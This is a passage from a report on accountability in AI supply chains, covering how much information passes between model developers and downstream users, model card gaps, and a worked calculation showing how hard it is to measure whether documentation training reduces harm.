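Twenty-seven interviews, some arranged through the researchers' own contacts, cannot show how common these attitudes are, but the pattern fits what other researchers expect when several companies share a system. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each company can plausibly blame another, and few keep the records that would show where the failure began or who could repair it. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists gaps between organisations and untraceable causes among the conditions that prevent accountability.

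### What information passes from one firm to the next

Researchers have recently begun to measure how much AI developers tell the companies that build on their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may reflect new questions and newly included companies, but most companies that were scored in both years also did worse.

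The companies disclosed least about their training data and computing, and about how people used the models after release and with what effect. An evaluator has to connect these two ends of the chain to trace a result back to a training course. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Business customers may ask more questions, but the index cannot show that this is the reason.

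A bank's contract with its supplier may give it more information than the public gets. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that studies AI practice, warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that providers increasingly share information privately. Private disclosure could help an evaluator employed by one of the parties, but not a data supplier three steps away. The report covers 13 providers. Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, summarises its main finding: more is known than ever about how people use these models, but not about how common harms and serious incidents are.

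Developers who publish their models for anyone to download have no such private channel, so documentation matters more. Many of them use the website Hugging Face, where *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied models adapted from earlier ones. The earlier model's card was on average about twice as long as the adapted model's. The shorter card may just avoid repetition, but a user who reads only that card could miss a warning.

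*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found practically no relationship between how often people downloaded a model and how thoroughly its makers documented it. Users often could not tell whether a model had acquired its safety behaviour from an earlier one. Standard formats do not guarantee useful contents. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined 97,940 AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of what went into a model. The files were valid but often had incomplete information on limitations, safety risks and intended use.

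*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from both sides of a model handover. It surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who build software with them. Only 22 per cent of the publishers said they fully documented more than four-fifths of their models, and nearly two-thirds said time pressure often or always prevented complete documentation.

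Readers can also miss documentation that exists. The survey asked publishers and users where 20 kinds of information belonged, and their answers differed significantly for 16. For example, about two-thirds of publishers described their training settings in a model's introductory file, while 42 per cent of users expected to find them in a separate configuration file. Only 31 per cent of users had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent.

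When either group suspected a flaw in a model they had built on, they relied more on testing their own product than on tracing the flaw's source. Users who found the documentation inadequate might also switch to another model. That may protect their customers, but the original publisher may never hear about it, and so would have no record of a real result.

Only about one in 14 of the publishers and one in 19 of the users Ajibode and colleagues invited took part in the survey. People who answer questions about documentation probably care about it more than most, so the true figures may be worse.

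### A worked example across several firms

These studies do not provide the probabilities an evaluator would need, but invented ones can show the size of the task. Suppose every dataset in a trial has a serious flaw, and training raises the share of datasets whose forms mention it from 20 to 30 per cent, the same improvement as in the trial of data teams. Suppose also that 40 per cent of later users read the form and, when it mentions the flaw, half of those readers act on it and avoid any harm. Without action, 10 per cent of deployments would harm someone.

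The share of deployments that cause harm is then:

Before training: 10% × (1 − 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.50) = 9.6%

After training: 10% × (1 − 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50) = 9.4%

A change that raised good documentation by half has reduced harm by about a fiftieth. With the same significance and power as in the trial of data teams, the number of deployments needed in each arm is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.096 × 0.904 + 0.094 × 0.906) ÷ (0.096 − 0.094)² ≈ 337,000

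Detecting the improvement in the forms took only 291 decisions per arm, before allowing for similarities within teams. Deployments that share a dataset will also tend to go wrong together. If each dataset fed ten deployments with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the trial would need about 640,000 deployments per arm. Some deployments would combine data from trained and untrained teams, so they would not clearly belong to either arm.

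The total depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time and again leaves out clustering.

| Assumption | Harm before | Harm after | Deployments per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.6% | 9.4% | 337,000 |
| Training raises documentation to 60%, not 30% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 20,500 |
| 80% of users read the form, not 40% | 9.2% | 8.8% | 80,000 |
| Every user reads the form and acts on any warning | 8.0% | 7.0% | 10,900 |
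| 20% of deployments would cause harm, not 10% | 19.2% | 18.8% | 151,000 |
| 1% of deployments would cause harm, not 10% | 0.96% | 0.94% | 3.7 million |
| Another firm in between passes on only half the forms | 9.8% | 9.7% | 1.4 million |

The trial has to detect a difference of 0.002, which is the rise in documentation (0.10) multiplied by the share of users who read it (0.40), the share of readers who act (0.50) and the underlying risk of harm (0.10). Halving the share who read or the share who act halves the difference, and the trial then needs about four times as many deployments, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Halving the risk of harm also halves the difference but only about doubles the number of deployments needed, because rarer events vary less by chance.

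The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful. The users who read forms may be careful people who would have spotted the flaw anyway, in which case better forms prevent less harm than calculated. If users read most carefully when a mistake would be serious, better forms prevent more harm than calculated.

An effect too small to detect may still be worth having. In the example, the workshop prevents harm in one deployment out of every 500. If that deployment is a bank's lending model, used to assess thousands of people a year, the workshop could easily justify its cost. Unless a trial was enormous, a finding of no difference in harm would therefore be weak evidence about whether the workshop had worked.

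### Testing the links separately

Supporters of a theory of change would test each step with a study of suitable size and multiply the results, rather than run that trial. The trial of data teams covers the forms. The data store's logs show how many users open them, at least inside the firm. An experiment could give some users a form that mentions the flaw and others the same form without the warning. If 5 per cent would change their plans without the warning and 25 per cent with it, about 50 users in each group would be enough.

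Multiplying the estimates compounds their uncertainty. Suppose the studies put the rise in documentation at 5 to 15 points, readership at 30 to 50 per cent, action at 40 to 60 per cent, and the risk of harm at 5 to 15 per cent. The central estimate is 20 deployments saved from harm in every 10,000, but the result would be 3 if every number were at the bottom of its range and 68 if every number were at the top. All four are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, but the firm could still honestly report only a rough estimate, not an observed result.

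The firm would still learn how much it could gain by reaching more users. If 40 per cent of users read the form and half of those readers act, the firm could get two and a half times the benefit by getting all users to act at the same rate as the readers, or by putting the warning where users cannot miss it. Deng and colleagues ask researchers to evaluate interventions "end-to-end" within the real workflows of organisations, and measuring the handovers as well as the training would be a practical way to begin.

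### Measuring a corrected model instead of a harm

An evaluator can also measure the step before harm by counting the projects that changed because of a warning, for instance by correcting the model or choosing other data. In the worked example, the share of such projects rises from 4 per cent (0.20 × 0.40 × 0.50) to 6 per cent. Detecting this increase takes about 1,860 projects per arm, roughly 1/180 of the number needed to detect the change in harm.

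However, nine out of ten of those changes would have made no difference to anybody, because only one deployment in ten was going to cause harm. The measure is valuable only with separate evidence that the flaw hurts people. A correction can also be superficial, as when practitioners delete the column for sex and assume the model is now fair. The evaluator should test the corrected model on data its developers have not seen.

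Outsiders can sometimes check whether a system has improved without the supplier's help. The Gender Shades audit compared commercial systems by testing them on photographs, and anyone who repeated the test later could see whether a supplier had reduced its errors. Similarly, a bank could test each new version of a lending model on the same set of past applications. The bank would learn whether the model had improved on those cases, but not whether a workshop at another company had contributed to the improvement.

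### Terms that bind several firms

If most of the effect disappears at the handovers, a company might do better to change the handovers than to train another team. Widder and Nafus suggest that customers should routinely ask AI suppliers for model cards and the sources of their data, much as buyers of physical goods often make similar requests. They also propose contracts to back up these requests. Suppliers would then be writing documentation for a customer, and engineers might stop treating it as a chore to hand to a contractor.

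The users surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues would probably welcome this. The measures they thought would help most included a compulsory model card template and a requirement to disclose which earlier models a new one depends on. Publishers preferred consistent names, version numbers and a diagram of a model's ancestry, which would make their own work easier. A voluntary standard written by publishers might therefore leave out what users need most.

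Procurement terms would also be easier to evaluate. Suppose a contract requires suppliers to document flaws and buyers to confirm that they have read the forms. As a result, 80 per cent of flaws appear on a form and 80 per cent of users read it. If half of those readers still act, harm falls from 9.6 to 6.8 per cent. A trial could detect that with about 1,500 deployments per arm before clustering. A large buyer such as a government could introduce the terms to its suppliers in random order, as the firm did with its workshop. This would measure the combined effect of the contract and any training, but that may be more useful to know.

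Many buyers, however, cannot dictate terms. Cobbe and colleagues observe that a small company depends on its AI provider far more than the provider depends on it, so it often has to accept a standard contract that disclaims the provider's responsibility for what happens. A contract may also produce forms full of stock phrases, which buyers tick off without reading. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes that regulators divide responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew and could control. That would help small buyers, but a regulator would first have to find out what each company knew.

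### Where results are within reach

Results are much easier to trace when one company both builds and uses a system. Cobbe and colleagues name Amazon, Microsoft and Google as companies that control many of the stages of producing and distributing AI, though they may still outsource data labelling. Widder and Nafus treat the largest companies that build and deploy their own products as exceptions to the arm's-length arrangements they describe.

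Results would be easier to trace if a company built its own speech recognition model and used it in its own dictation app. With users' permission, it could have people transcribe a random sample of recordings and compare how many words the model gets wrong for speakers with different accents. Errors are frequent, the correct answer is usually clear, and the company doesn't need a supplier's permission to count them. If it has dozens of teams working on different languages, it could give half of them the ethics training first and compare how much the gap in errors between accents shrinks in each half.

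A bank that builds its own lending model is nearly as well placed. It knows how it collected the data, receives the complaints and could lend to a random sample of the applicants its model rejects to find out which of them would have repaid. But if the bank has only one model, it has only one case from which to judge the workshop's effect, however many applicants the model scores. It could show that the error gap fell after the workshop, but it might not be able to rule out that the new head of data had reduced it.

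Some companies can trace some of their systems' effects. Partnership on AI considers model providers well positioned to collect and analyse information about these effects. A provider that runs a model on its own servers may be able to count how often users ask it to assess a loan application, and test whether its answers differ by group, but it would not usually learn whether the applicant got the loan. A developer that releases its model for download may not know that a bank is using it. This is one reason why the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) urges British policymakers to consider how a system is released when they decide who should deal with its harms.
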